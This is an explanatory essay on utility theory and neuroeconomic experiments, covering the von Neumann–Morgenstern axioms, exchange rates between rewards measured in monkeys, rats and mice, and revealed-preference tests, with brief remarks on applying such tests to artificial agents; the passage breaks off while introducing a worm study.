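# Whether animals value different goods on one common scale, and what a coherent utility function implies for artificial agents

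## What would it mean for an animal or a machine to have a utility function?

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. Economists use the idea to describe how people choose. Neuroscientists have applied it to monkeys choosing between foods and juices, and artificial intelligence researchers ask whether capable machines will have utility functions. Food, safety, rest and company have little in common, yet an animal has to give up some of one to get more of another. The idea appeals largely because it would put all these goods on a single scale, where any two can be compared.

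Neuroscientists call such a scale a common currency. The 2015 commentary *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes its existence as a central axiom of economic models of choice. The claim that an animal has a common currency can be modest or very strong, and the modest version is much easier to support with evidence. Distinguishing these versions requires a few definitions from decision theory, the study of how preferences, beliefs and choices fit together.

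### Preferences and rankings

When a monkey chooses between one raisin and one piece of apple, neither choice is correct or mistaken, because it depends on what the monkey likes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value*, used this example and wrote that behavioural evidence suggests the animal assigns a value to each option and chooses accordingly. If the monkey takes the raisin once, that single choice is far from enough to show that it assigns values in this way.

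Experimenters therefore repeat the offer many times. *Risky choice* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz, 2022), a study of three rhesus macaques, counted a monkey as preferring an option when it chose that option in more than half of the trials, with a statistical test to rule out luck. A monkey that chose each option equally often was counted as indifferent. By this standard, an animal that takes the raisin over the apple 80 times in 100 prefers raisins. Economists call this a revealed preference, meaning one that an observer infers from what the agent chose when other options were available. For most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a preference is instead a judgement that one option is better than another, and that judgement explains the choice. Monkeys cannot report their judgements, so animal experiments measure revealed preferences.

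An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. A monkey with complete preferences, offered a raisin and a piece of apple, either prefers one or finds them equally good. Completeness is nearly automatic on the revealed-preference reading, because the monkey has to take something, but it is a substantive requirement on the philosophers' reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of comparing a world in which two more people learn to read with a world in which two more people live to sixty. Someone might have no view about which is better, which is different from thinking them exactly equal. If a monkey is exactly indifferent between the raisin and the apple, a slightly larger raisin should make it prefer the raisin. A monkey with no view may still have none after the improvement. Simply counting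 choices between the original options can fail to distinguish the two monkeys, because both might split their choices evenly.

Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. In an experiment that the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and a colleague published in 1999, monkeys preferred raisins to apple and apple to cereal, so if their preferences were transitive, they would also prefer raisins to cereal. An agent can violate transitivity by attending to a different feature in each comparison. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks. Each comparison may be sensible, yet the buyer may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Some philosophers take such cases to show that transitivity is optional. John Broome replies that the worth of a fully described option should not depend on what it is compared with.

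If an agent has finitely many options, we can assign them numbers that match its preferences if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. The resulting utility function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. For the monkey, we could assign 3 to a raisin, 2 to apple and 1 to cereal, or equally 100, 2 and 1.

Averaging ordinal numbers is a mistake because the gaps between them are meaningless. A coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first seems better. But the best outcome could just as well be numbered 10, since that preserves the order, and then the second coin flip averages 5. The apparent winner depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. An account of choice under risk needs numbers with meaningful gaps, which a cardinal utility function supplies.

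### From a ranking to a scale with distances

The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure the gaps with gambles. For the monkey, we can set the utility of cereal at 0 and the utility of a raisin at 1. We then offer a choice between a piece of apple for certain and a gamble that yields a raisin with some probability and cereal otherwise, and adjust the probability until the monkey is indifferent. If the chance of a raisin is then three in four, the apple has a utility of 3/4. If it is one in ten, the apple has a utility of 1/10, so replacing cereal with apple is only a tenth as large an improvement as replacing it with a raisin.

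The procedure assumes that the monkey values a gamble at its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this assumption is correct exactly when the monkey's preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions.

Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in an agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the monkey, there must be some chance of a raisin, with cereal otherwise, that is exactly as good as a piece of apple. Continuity can hold even when one outcome is terrible, though people sometimes doubt this. Many people who would deny that they'd accept any risk of death for $10 would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing roads occasionally kills people.

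Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. A monkey that prefers a raisin to a piece of apple should prefer a coin flip between a raisin and cereal to a coin flip between a piece of apple and cereal. Both coin flips give the same chance of cereal, so the monkey's choice should depend only on whether it prefers the raisin or the apple.

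Of the four conditions, independence is the one people most famously violate. Maurice Allais described the standard case in 1953, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The other pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100, and nothing on ticket 1. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the people who took the sure $2,400 now choose the option that could pay $2,500. The two choices differ only on tickets where both options pay the same, so the switch violates independence, and no utilities for the three sums of money can reproduce it. Some theorists reply that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 involves regret, which makes it a worse outcome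 than getting nothing otherwise. Relabelling the outcomes this way removes the inconsistency, but relabelling could excuse any violation.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem ties the conditions together. An agent's preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For a gamble with outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

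EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The agent needs preferences over every gamble that one can build from the outcomes, including gambles whose prizes are further gambles.

Suppose a raisin is the best outcome and cereal the worst. Continuity implies that every outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between a raisin and cereal, and the chance of a raisin in that gamble serves as the outcome's utility. Independence implies that swapping a prize for something equally good doesn't change how good the whole gamble is, so one can replace every prize with its equivalent raisin-or-cereal gamble. This reduces the whole gamble to a single overall chance of a raisin. For example, a coin flip between an apple, with utility 3/4, and cereal, with utility 0, reduces to a 3/8 chance of a raisin, which is also the coin flip's expected utility. An agent that prefers raisins to cereal will prefer whichever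 gamble reduces to the higher chance of a raisin.

The values 0 for cereal and 1 for a raisin were arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, apple would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up. In general, replacing u with au + b, for any positive a and any b, leaves every preference unchanged, because each gamble's expected utility changes from EU to a × EU + b, which keeps the gambles in the same order. Any other change to the utilities would get the agent's ranking of some gambles wrong. The function is therefore called unique up to the choice of zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in where they put zero and in the size of a degree.

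That remaining freedom limits what we can say with the numbers. We can say that the step from cereal to apple is three times the step from apple to a raisin, because this stays true when the scale changes. We can't say that a raisin has twice the utility of an apple, or compare utilities between two animals. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured utility functions for juice in two monkeys on a scale from 0 to 1 with arbitrarily chosen end points. They did not average the two animals' results because nothing tied one monkey's scale to the other's.

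### Certainty equivalents and attitudes to risk

When the outcomes are amounts of one good, such as juice or money, the utility function is a curve, and its shape determines how the agent treats risk. The two are connected by the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as a given gamble. An experimenter can find it by adjusting a safe offer until the animal chooses it as often as the gamble.

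A 50/50 gamble on 0 or 4 units of juice pays 2 units on average. Its certainty equivalent is the sure amount whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. With u(x) = √x, the two outcomes have utilities 0 and 2, so the expected utility is 1 and the certainty equivalent is 1 unit. With u(x) = x², the utilities are 0 and 16, so the expected utility is 8 and the certainty equivalent is √8, or about 2.83 units.

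| Utility function | Utilities of 0 and 4 units | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent | Attitude to this gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | Risk-averse |
| x | 0 and 4 | 2 | 2 | Neutral |
| x² | 0 and 16 | 8 | about 2.83 | Risk-seeking |

An agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payoff and risk-seeking if it is above. The difference depends on marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of the good, which is the slope of the utility curve. Under √x, the first unit of juice adds 1 to utility and the fourth adds only about 0.27, so an agent that starts with a sure 2 units loses more utility by dropping to 0 than it gains by rising to 4. Under x², the first unit adds 1 and the fourth adds 7, so the possible gain outweighs the possible loss. A curve that flattens as amounts grow is called concave and corresponds to risk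 aversion, while a curve that steepens is called convex and corresponds to risk seeking. The same curve can be convex over one range of amounts and concave over another.

The curve may reflect the agent's attitude to risk as well as how much it enjoys each amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rivals to expected utility gives an example. One person loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. Another enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but hates to give up a guaranteed cup for a chance at more. Both would take one cup over a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility theory can describe both people only with a concave curve, which misstates how much the second drinker values an extra cup. The economist John Quiggin recounts in *Expected utility* (2002) that von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back cardinal utility for the analysis of risk but denied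 that its being cardinal had any normative significance.

Attributing all caution to the curvature of the utility function also leads to odd conclusions about large bets. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse a 50/50 bet to lose $100 or win $110 at every level of wealth, it must also refuse a 50/50 bet to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large. Many people might refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second if the prize were a billion dollars, which suggests that curvature alone doesn't explain caution about small bets.

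### Weak and strong versions of a common scale

In the least demanding sense, an animal values different goods on one scale if its choices can be ranked. A monkey that takes raisins over apple, apple over cereal, and raisins over cereal meets this condition, and an ordinal utility function describes all of these choices. We cannot infer from them how much apple would make up for a lost raisin. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, the psychiatrist and philosopher Chandra Sripada (2026) does not count a ranking alone as a common currency. Sripada's definition requires the scale to also capture the sizes of values, or of the differences between them.

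A more demanding version is that goods exchange at consistent rates. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) describes a monkey that generally prefers grape juice to apple juice but, given a choice between one unit of grape and three of apple, takes the grape only half the time, so its exchange rate is three apple to one grape. Rates are consistent if multiplying the rate between a first and second good by the rate between the second and a third gives the rate between the first and third. Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, report a session in which a capuchin treated one Cheerio as worth 0.9 pieces of dried pineapple, and one piece of pineapple as worth 2.4 Rice Krispies. Multiplying these gives about 2.2 Rice Krispies per Cheerio, which matches the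 rate they measured when they offered those two foods directly. They could not have predicted that rate from a ranking of the three foods alone.

From the three-to-one rate, the Harvard Gazette concludes that the grape juice has three times the value of the apple juice. The choices alone don't establish this. Suppose a monkey picks whichever offer has the larger total v = a + 3g, where a is the amount of apple juice and g the amount of grape. A second monkey that went by √v and a third that went by v² would make the same choices between sure offers, and so have the same exchange rate, because a larger total always has a larger square root and a larger square. But if we treat their scores as utilities, their certainty equivalents for the 50/50 gamble on 0 or 4 units of apple juice are 2, 1 and 2.83 units. Even precise exchange rates between sure amounts therefore don't determine a monkey's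 attitude to risk.

The strongest version closes that gap by requiring one cardinal function to govern both trade-offs between goods and choices under risk, so that results from one kind of choice predict results in the other. For the monkey whose utility is √v, a 50/50 gamble on nothing or 4/3 units of grape juice is as good as one on nothing or 4 units of apple juice. The apple gamble is worth 1 unit of apple juice, so the grape gamble should be worth a third of a unit of grape juice. An experimenter could work this out before offering the monkey any gambles on grape juice. If the monkey instead valued the grape gamble at two thirds of a unit, the gamble's average payoff, it would be risk-averse about apple juice and risk-neutral about grape juice. No single function of v could describe both attitudes, even if the monkey's rankings and exchange rates were perfectly consistent.

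None of these definitions requires a brain, so they apply unchanged to machines. For example, a program that rents computers might trade money against waiting time. One could check whether its choices form a ranking, whether it pays a steady price per minute saved, and whether the function that fits those prices also predicts when it will rent a cheap machine that may fail.

An agent that passes every such test acts as if it maximised a utility function, but the tests do not show how it makes its choices. As Sripada notes, standard expected utility theory does not specify the mechanism that generates the preferences. The tests also do not show whether the agent ought to choose this way, because the theorem identifies the preferences that fit an expected-utility function without giving any agent a reason to have them.

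## How are exchange rates between different rewards measured?

The rate of three units of apple juice to one of grape comes from a method Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used with monkeys in 2006. A monkey chooses between one unit of a juice it prefers and increasing amounts of a juice it likes less. The exchange rate is the amount of the second juice at which the monkey chooses each option equally often.

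### From choices to a rate

In the lecture *Choices, Values and Neurons*, Padoa Schioppa (2010) describes a single trial. The monkey looks at the centre of a screen for 1.5 seconds. Two offers then appear, one on each side, such as one unit of juice A and four units of juice B. After one to two seconds the monkey gets a signal to respond, looks towards the offer it wants, and receives that juice. The amounts and sides change unpredictably from trial to trial, so a monkey that always looked left would not produce an orderly trade-off.

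Over a session, the offers range from one unit of B against two of A to ten units of B against one of A. For each offer, the experimenter calculates the percentage of trials in which the monkey chose B, plots these percentages against the ratio of B to A, and fits an S-shaped curve. The exchange rate is the ratio at which the curve crosses 50%. In one session, where A was water and B was a low-sugar Kool-Aid, the curve crossed at 4.1, so one unit of water was worth 4.1 units of Kool-Aid. This value was interpolated from the curve, since the nearest offers were four to one and six to one.

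One common curve for this purpose is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + (ρ/r)^η),

where P(B) is the probability of choosing B, r is the number of units of B on offer per unit of A, ρ is the exchange rate and η is the steepness. When r equals ρ, the probability is one half, whatever the steepness. The table shows two imaginary animals that both trade at three to one.

| Units of B offered against one of A | Chooses B if η = 4 | Chooses B if η = 1 |
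|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
| 2 | 16% | 40% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 99% | 77% |

The second animal has the same exchange rate but takes the worse offer much more often. It may be inattentive, it may be bad at telling amounts apart, or its preferences may waver. We can't tell which from the curve alone.

Rates differ between monkeys, juices and sessions, so a rate describes how one animal traded two juices in one session, not a fixed property of either juice.

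While the monkeys chose, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. They needed the exchange rate to interpret the recordings, because it converts every offer into units of one juice. They found three kinds of neuron, which Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe:

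- Offer value cells fire according to the value of one particular juice on offer.
- Chosen value cells fire according to the value of whatever the monkey takes. At a rate of three to one, they fire about equally for six units of apple juice and for two of grape.
- Taste cells fire according to which juice the monkey takes, regardless of the amount.

These three variables explained the neurons' activity significantly better than the alternatives the experimenters tried, including the total value of both offers and the difference between them. The activity did not depend on which side a juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to look to get it.

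The firing of a chosen value cell gives a second estimate of the exchange rate. In one session, the monkey's choices implied that one unit of A was worth 3.2 units of B. One cell's firing changed about 3.0 (±1.4) times as much per unit of A as per unit of B. The two estimates agree, but the error in the second is large enough that it would also fit a rate of two to one or four to one.

### Whether separate rates fit together

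One exchange rate is weak evidence for a common scale, because a monkey could have a separate trading rule for each pair of juices and each rule would still give a good curve. Three juices allow a stronger test. On a common scale, multiplying two of the rates should give the third, as it did for the capuchin that traded Cheerios, pineapple and Rice Krispies. Unrelated rules would pass this test only by luck. If one unit of grape juice is worth three of apple, and one of apple is worth 1.5 of water, one of grape should be worth 4.5 of water. If the rate measured directly between grape and water is six instead, the monkey's ranking is still transitive, but its rates do not fit on one scale of this simple kind.

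In a 2008 study, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys three juices in pairs (A with B, B with C, and C with A) within the same session, varying the amounts. They ran 124 sessions and recorded from 557 neurons. Padoa-Schioppa describes the monkeys' choices as showing value transitivity, meaning that the exchange rate between A and C equals the rate between A and B multiplied by the rate between B and C.

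The recordings suggested a reason. According to the Harvard Gazette, the neurons' firing did not depend on whether the experimenters offered B against A or against C. The researchers call this menu invariance. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai explain that an animal that chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A can be acting on values only if the value of some good changes with the alternative. For instance, A might be worth a lot next to B and little next to C. Values that stay the same whatever the alternative cannot produce such a cycle.

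Exchange rates would also be hard to interpret if they shifted with the largest amount on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that monkeys' preferences stayed the same when experimenters changed the range of values. There was some reason to expect a shift, because offer value cells adapt to the range in a session, so a unit of value changes their firing less when the range is wide.

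*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports a version of the three-way test in which rats made the comparisons over several days. The rats chose between types of food pellet, with a different pair in each session. The experimenters applied the product rule to 15 sets of three pairs and describe the rats' choices as transitive across days, which suggests that the exchange rates were fairly stable as well as consistent.

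An animal can fail this test even if it values everything on a common scale. Suppose a monkey's value for apple juice is the square root of the amount, so that one unit is worth 1 and three units are worth about 1.73. Let one unit of grape juice also be worth 1.73, and let every 1.5 units of water be worth 1. One unit of grape then trades for three of apple, and one of apple for 1.5 of water. The product rule predicts that one unit of grape will trade for 4.5 of water, but it trades for only about 2.6. The rule fails because the third unit of apple juice adds less value than the first, while every unit of water adds the same. Passing the test therefore supports a common scale on which the values of the different drinks grow with amount in the same way.

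### Juice type, risk and food on one scale

All of these rates compare sure amounts. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, added risk to the comparison. Two rhesus monkeys each learned six visual cues. Each cue signaled a type of juice and an amount. The type was blackcurrant, a second juice (strawberry for monkey A, orange for monkey B), or an even chance of either. The amount was either a sure 0.45 ml or an even chance of 0.3 ml or 0.6 ml. Every cue delivered 0.45 ml on average, so differences in average volume could not explain a preference between cues.

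The monkeys chose between all pairs of the six cues over four days, 1,440 times for monkey A and 1,510 times for monkey B. Lak and colleagues checked all 20 sets of three cues for transitivity. They used two standards because a monkey does not choose the same way every time. If a monkey takes cue a over cue b 80% of the time, and b over c 65% of the time, the weak standard requires it to take a over c more than half the time. The strong standard requires at least 80%, the larger of the two percentages. An animal that compares values on one scale, with some noise, should meet the strong standard, because the gap in value between a and c is at least as large as either of the other two gaps.

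Both monkeys met the weak standard in all 20 sets. Monkey A met the strong standard in 15 and monkey B in 14. Monkey A's five failures could easily be due to chance. It preferred blackcurrant juice and was indifferent to these risks, so its six cues formed three tied pairs, and 12 of the 20 sets contain one of those ties. If b and c are tied, the monkey is equally likely to choose a over either. But in a limited number of trials, the measured percentage of choices for a will often be slightly lower against c than against b, and the set then fails.

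Lak and colleagues also tested whether the strengths of the preferences fitted together. They used a rule in which odds multiply, much as exchange rates do:

P(a,c) = P(a,b)P(b,c) / [P(a,b)P(b,c) + (1 − P(a,b))(1 − P(b,c))],

where P(a,b) is the probability of choosing a over b. For the monkey that takes a over b 80% of the time and b over c 65% of the time, the rule predicts that it will take a over c 88% of the time. The predictions correlated with the observed percentages at 0.68 in monkey A and 0.82 in monkey B, so each cue's value depended little on which other cue appeared with it.

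The experimenters measured each cue's value in millilitres of blackcurrant juice. A monkey chose between a cue and a bar whose height showed a guaranteed amount of that juice. If the monkey took the cue, the next bar showed more juice, and if it took the bar, the next one showed less. The steps grew when the monkey repeated a choice and halved when it switched, until they fell below 0.02 ml, usually after 15 to 20 trials. The experimenters repeated this procedure 25 times per cue with monkey A and 40 times with monkey B. The values agreed well with the earlier choices between cues. The larger the difference in value between two cues, the more often the monkey had chosen the higher-valued one, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.93.

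They then showed the cues one at a time, without offering a choice, while recording from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. These neurons respond to prediction errors, the differences between the reward an animal expected and the reward it gets or now has reason to expect. Before each cue, the monkey could expect only the average value of the six, so a cue worth more than that should raise the neurons' firing and a cue worth less should lower it. This happened, and in about two thirds of the neurons the size of the response followed the cue's value in millilitres. That value explained a little over a quarter of the variation in the neurons' responses. After averaging across neurons, it explained 78% in one monkey and 84% in the other.

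Cues that a monkey valued equally drew indistinguishable responses even when they predicted different rewards. Responses varied with the type of juice in both monkeys, but they varied with risk only in monkey B, which liked risk. Monkey A was indifferent to the risks.

Monkey B then chose between juice and food, a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut. It preferred the food to small amounts of juice but large amounts of juice to the food, and its choices were transitive in every combination of cues. Of 20 further dopamine neurons, 15 responded in line with the reward's value, measured as an equivalent amount of juice, whether the cue predicted food or juice. This is better evidence for a common scale than a comparison of two juices, because food and juice differ in texture and in their effects on the body, but it comes from only one animal.

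### Nutrients, effort and mice

The same approach can measure how much animals value the ingredients of a food. Huang, Sutcliffe and Grabenhorst (2021), in *Preferences for nutrients and sensory food qualities identify biological sources*, gave three monkeys dairy drinks that were high or low in fat and high or low in sugar, with the flavour and other ingredients matched. In one monkey's choices, a unit of the high-fat drink was worth 1.52 units of the drink low in both. Another monkey valued a unit of the high-sugar drink at 32 units of the drink low in both, which is close to refusing to trade. The monkeys preferred the high-sugar drink to the high-fat drink even though both contained the same energy, so calories alone do not explain their choices.

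Huang and colleagues converted each offer into units of the low-nutrient drink and used the results to predict choices they had left out when estimating the rates. The predictions were good for all three monkeys. The weights on fat and sugar estimated with peach-flavoured drinks also predicted choices with blackcurrant-flavoured drinks, accurately in two monkeys and less well in the third. This is useful evidence because a list of preferences among particular drinks could not be used to predict choices with a new flavour.

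Monkeys also trade juice for things they can't consume. In an experiment by Watson and Platt that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review, male macaques gave up some juice to see pictures of females' hindquarters.

Effort can be measured on the same scale, as a loss of value. In *Worth the work?* (Burrell, Pastor-Bernier and Schultz, 2023), two monkeys moved a joystick whose resistance the experimenters set at six levels, up to about 10 newtons. One option offered a fixed amount of juice for almost no effort, while the other required more effort and offered varying amounts of juice. When a monkey is indifferent between the two, the extra juice measures how much value the extra effort takes away. If a monkey is indifferent between 0.4 ml for almost no effort and 0.6 ml for a hard push, the extra effort cancels out the value of the additional 0.2 ml. In many rodent experiments, more effort also means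 a longer delay, because pressing a lever more times takes longer. In this experiment, the juice came one second after the movement at every level of resistance.

Burrell and colleagues then tested whether the values of juice and effort combine. They estimated the value of juice from choices in which only the juice differed, and the disutility of effort from choices in which only the effort differed. Subtracting the disutility from the value predicted choices in which both differed, and did so better than rules that reduce the reward's value by a proportion as effort rises. But the disutility of effort varied. After a run of hard pushes, both monkeys became more willing to push hard again. The experimenters could explain this by assuming that a monkey judges effort against the level it has recently come to expect, so the amount of juice needed to offset a push depends partly on how hard the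 monkey has recently been pushing.

Mice can do the juice task if smells replace pictures. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) trained 19 mice to choose between water and sugar water. The type of odour signalled the drink, its concentration signalled the amount, and the mouse licked one of two spouts to choose. On average, a unit of the preferred drink was worth 2.39 units of the other. The mice chose less consistently than monkeys do, so their choice curve was flatter.

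The mice might have had trouble smelling weak odours, in which case the curve would have reflected their sense of smell more than their preferences. Kuwabara and colleagues therefore trained two of the mice with the code reversed, so that a weaker odour meant more liquid. These two mice's exchange rates and consistency did not differ significantly from those of the other 17.

### Brain stimulation against sugar and salt

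Some of the hardest comparisons come from older experiments that used a reward that bypasses the senses. Rats will press a lever frantically to send electrical pulses into a bundle of nerve fibres in the forebrain, even if they miss their only meal of the day. *On the neural computation of utility* (Shizgal and Conover, 1996) describes experiments in which rats chose between this stimulation and a squirt of concentrated sugar solution into the mouth. A tube drained the solution from the stomach so that the rats would not fill up.

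The sugar stayed the same while the number of stimulation pulses varied. One hungry rat almost always chose the sugar when the stimulation was weak, switched to stimulation as it grew stronger, and was indifferent between the two at about 43 pulses. The rat also chose sugar over trains of 34 and 38 pulses, although it worked for those same trains when no sugar was available. If it had taken any stimulation strong enough to work for, it would have chosen those trains even when sugar was available. Shizgal and Conover conclude that the rat was comparing the two rewards in a common system of measurement.

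They next had the rat choose between stimulation alone and sugar combined with a 43-pulse train. The rat had given up sugar alone for a train of about 48 pulses, but it gave up the combination only for one of 68, so it had evidently added some value for the extra stimulation. This goes beyond the juice experiments, where a monkey only has to compare two rewards, not combine them. Reviewing the same work, Shizgal (1997), in *Neural basis of utility estimation*, argues that two rewards can add up only if they share a property that the animal's evaluation system registers.

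The exchange rate also changed with the rat's needs. Salt water competed successfully with stimulation only after the experimenters used a drug to deplete the rat of sodium. The rat worked about as hard for stimulation alone in either state. When the experimenters closed the stomach tube, sugar solution built up in the gut and rats lost their preference for sugar plus stimulation over stimulation alone. Two of them came to prefer stimulation alone. Rewards can evidently share a scale even though hunger or salt loss changes the value of one and not the other. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found a milder form of this with juices. As monkeys choosing between pairs of rewards kept drinking, some rewards lost more value than others.

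Rats do not always value brain stimulation more than food, even though they press levers frantically for it. *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017) reports experiments in which rats either preferred sugar pellets to stimulation or had no clear preference.

### What exchange rates leave undetermined

Exchange rates in pulses or millilitres don't show how utility grows with amount. If value were proportional to pulses, adding a 43-pulse train to the sugar would have raised the number of pulses needed to match it by 43, but the increase was 20. This may be because weak stimulation is worth almost nothing, so a few pulses beyond that level add a lot of value. That fits experiments reviewed by Shizgal, in which Gallistel and colleagues found that the reward from stimulation grew rapidly above a threshold and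 then levelled off.

Burrell and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when effort is measured in juice. Suppose the utility of x ml of juice is √x and a hard push reduces utility by 0.2. If the easy option offers 0.25 ml, which has a utility of 0.5, the hard option must offer 0.49 ml, which has a utility of 0.7, to be equally attractive. It then appears to take an extra 0.24 ml to make up for the push. If the easy option offers 0.49 ml, the hard option must offer 0.81 ml, and the same push appears to require an extra 0.32 ml. The experimenters therefore estimated a utility curve for juice rather than relying on a single exchange rate in millilitres.

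Including gambles among the options, as Lak and colleagues did, gives some information about the curvature of the utility function, but only for the amounts in those gambles. Monkey A was indifferent between a sure 0.45 ml and a gamble on 0.3 ml or 0.6 ml, which on its own would suggest a straight line. But it valued a wider gamble, on 0.1 ml or 1.2 ml, above a sure amount equal to that gamble's average.

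We also can't safely work out the exchange rate between two goods that an animal has never had to choose between. The three-juice experiments suggest multiplying their rates through a third good, and this seems to work for similar drinks, but it may not work for food and water. Shizgal describes experiments in which a rat had a fixed number of lever presses to divide between the two. Requiring more presses for one did little to shift the rat's presses to the other, because no amount of food relieves thirst. According to Shizgal (1998), a later essay also called *On the neural computation of utility*, brain stimulation is a good substitute for both food and water. A rat might therefore give up food for stimulation, and stimulation for water, at rates that an experimenter could measure precisely. Multiplying those rates would give an exchange rate between food and water, but a thirsty rat might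 not accept any amount of food at that rate.

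## Are animals' choices consistent enough for a single utility function?

An animal can have a utility function even if its exchange rates between goods vary. A rat could be maximising a single function of food and water even if the rate at which it trades one for the other depends on how much it has of each. Economists can test for such a function while assuming almost nothing about its shape, by observing which combinations of goods an agent chooses as prices change and checking whether any of those choices contradict each other.

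### How purchases can contradict each other

Suppose a shopper has 8 to spend each day. On Monday an orange costs 2 and an apple costs 1, and the shopper buys 3 oranges and 2 apples. On Tuesday an orange costs 1 and an apple costs 2, and the shopper buys 2 oranges and 3 apples.

| Bundle | Cost on Monday | Cost on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 3 oranges and 2 apples | 8 (bought) | 7 |
| 2 oranges and 3 apples | 7 | 8 (bought) |

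On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's 2 oranges and 3 apples with enough left over for a fourth apple. If more fruit is always better, Monday's purchase must be better than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday the shopper could have bought Monday's 3 oranges and 2 apples with enough left over for a fourth orange, so Tuesday's purchase must also be better than Monday's, and no utility function can rank each purchase above the other.

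The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer ones. An agent directly reveals a preference for A over B if it buys A when it could have afforded B. If it also buys B, at other prices, when it could have afforded C, it indirectly reveals a preference for A over C. Longer chains of purchases reveal preferences in the same way. Under the axiom, an agent that has revealed a preference for A over C, directly or indirectly, never buys C when A would have cost less.

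The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function in which more is always better if and only if it contains no such contradictions. A utility maximiser would obviously never contradict itself. More surprisingly, Afriat showed that a utility function can be constructed for any finite set of purchases without contradictions.

Suppose the shopper had instead bought 2 oranges and 4 apples on Monday, and 4 oranges and 2 apples on Tuesday. Each bundle would have cost 10 on the other day, so these purchases don't conflict. If o is the number of oranges and a the number of apples, one utility function that fits them is whichever is smaller of 2o + a and o + 2a. On Monday, 2o + a is simply the cost of a bundle, so nothing affordable can score above 8, and the shopper's purchase scores exactly 8. The same is true of o + 2a on Tuesday. Afriat's general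 construction works in the same way, with one expression for each day t:

U(x) = the smallest, over all days t, of uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x on day t − budget on day t).

When the purchases satisfy the axiom, there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ that make each day's purchase the best affordable one.

Other functions can fit the same purchases. Under the product o × a, the best choice is also 2 oranges and 4 apples on Monday, and 4 oranges and 2 apples on Tuesday. But the product gives 8 apples and no oranges a score of 0, while the first function gives them 8, as high as anything the shopper bought. We can't tell from the purchases which function is right. Both functions are only ordinal, so we can't infer attitudes to risk from either.

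Animals make mistakes, so researchers also measure how serious the contradictions are. To compute Afriat's efficiency index, they recalculate what the agent could have afforded, shrinking every budget by the same proportion just until the contradictions disappear. The index is the fraction of each budget that remains, so it is 1 if there were no contradictions to begin with. For the original shopper it is 7/8 (0.875), because each rejected bundle cost 7 out of a budget of 8. The test needs only prices and choices, so researchers can apply it to anything that chooses, from worms to language models.

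### A worm with 302 neurons

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, applied the test to a microscopic roundworm with only 302 neurons. The worms chose between *Comamonas*, a bacterium on which they grow well, and *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow somewhat less well.

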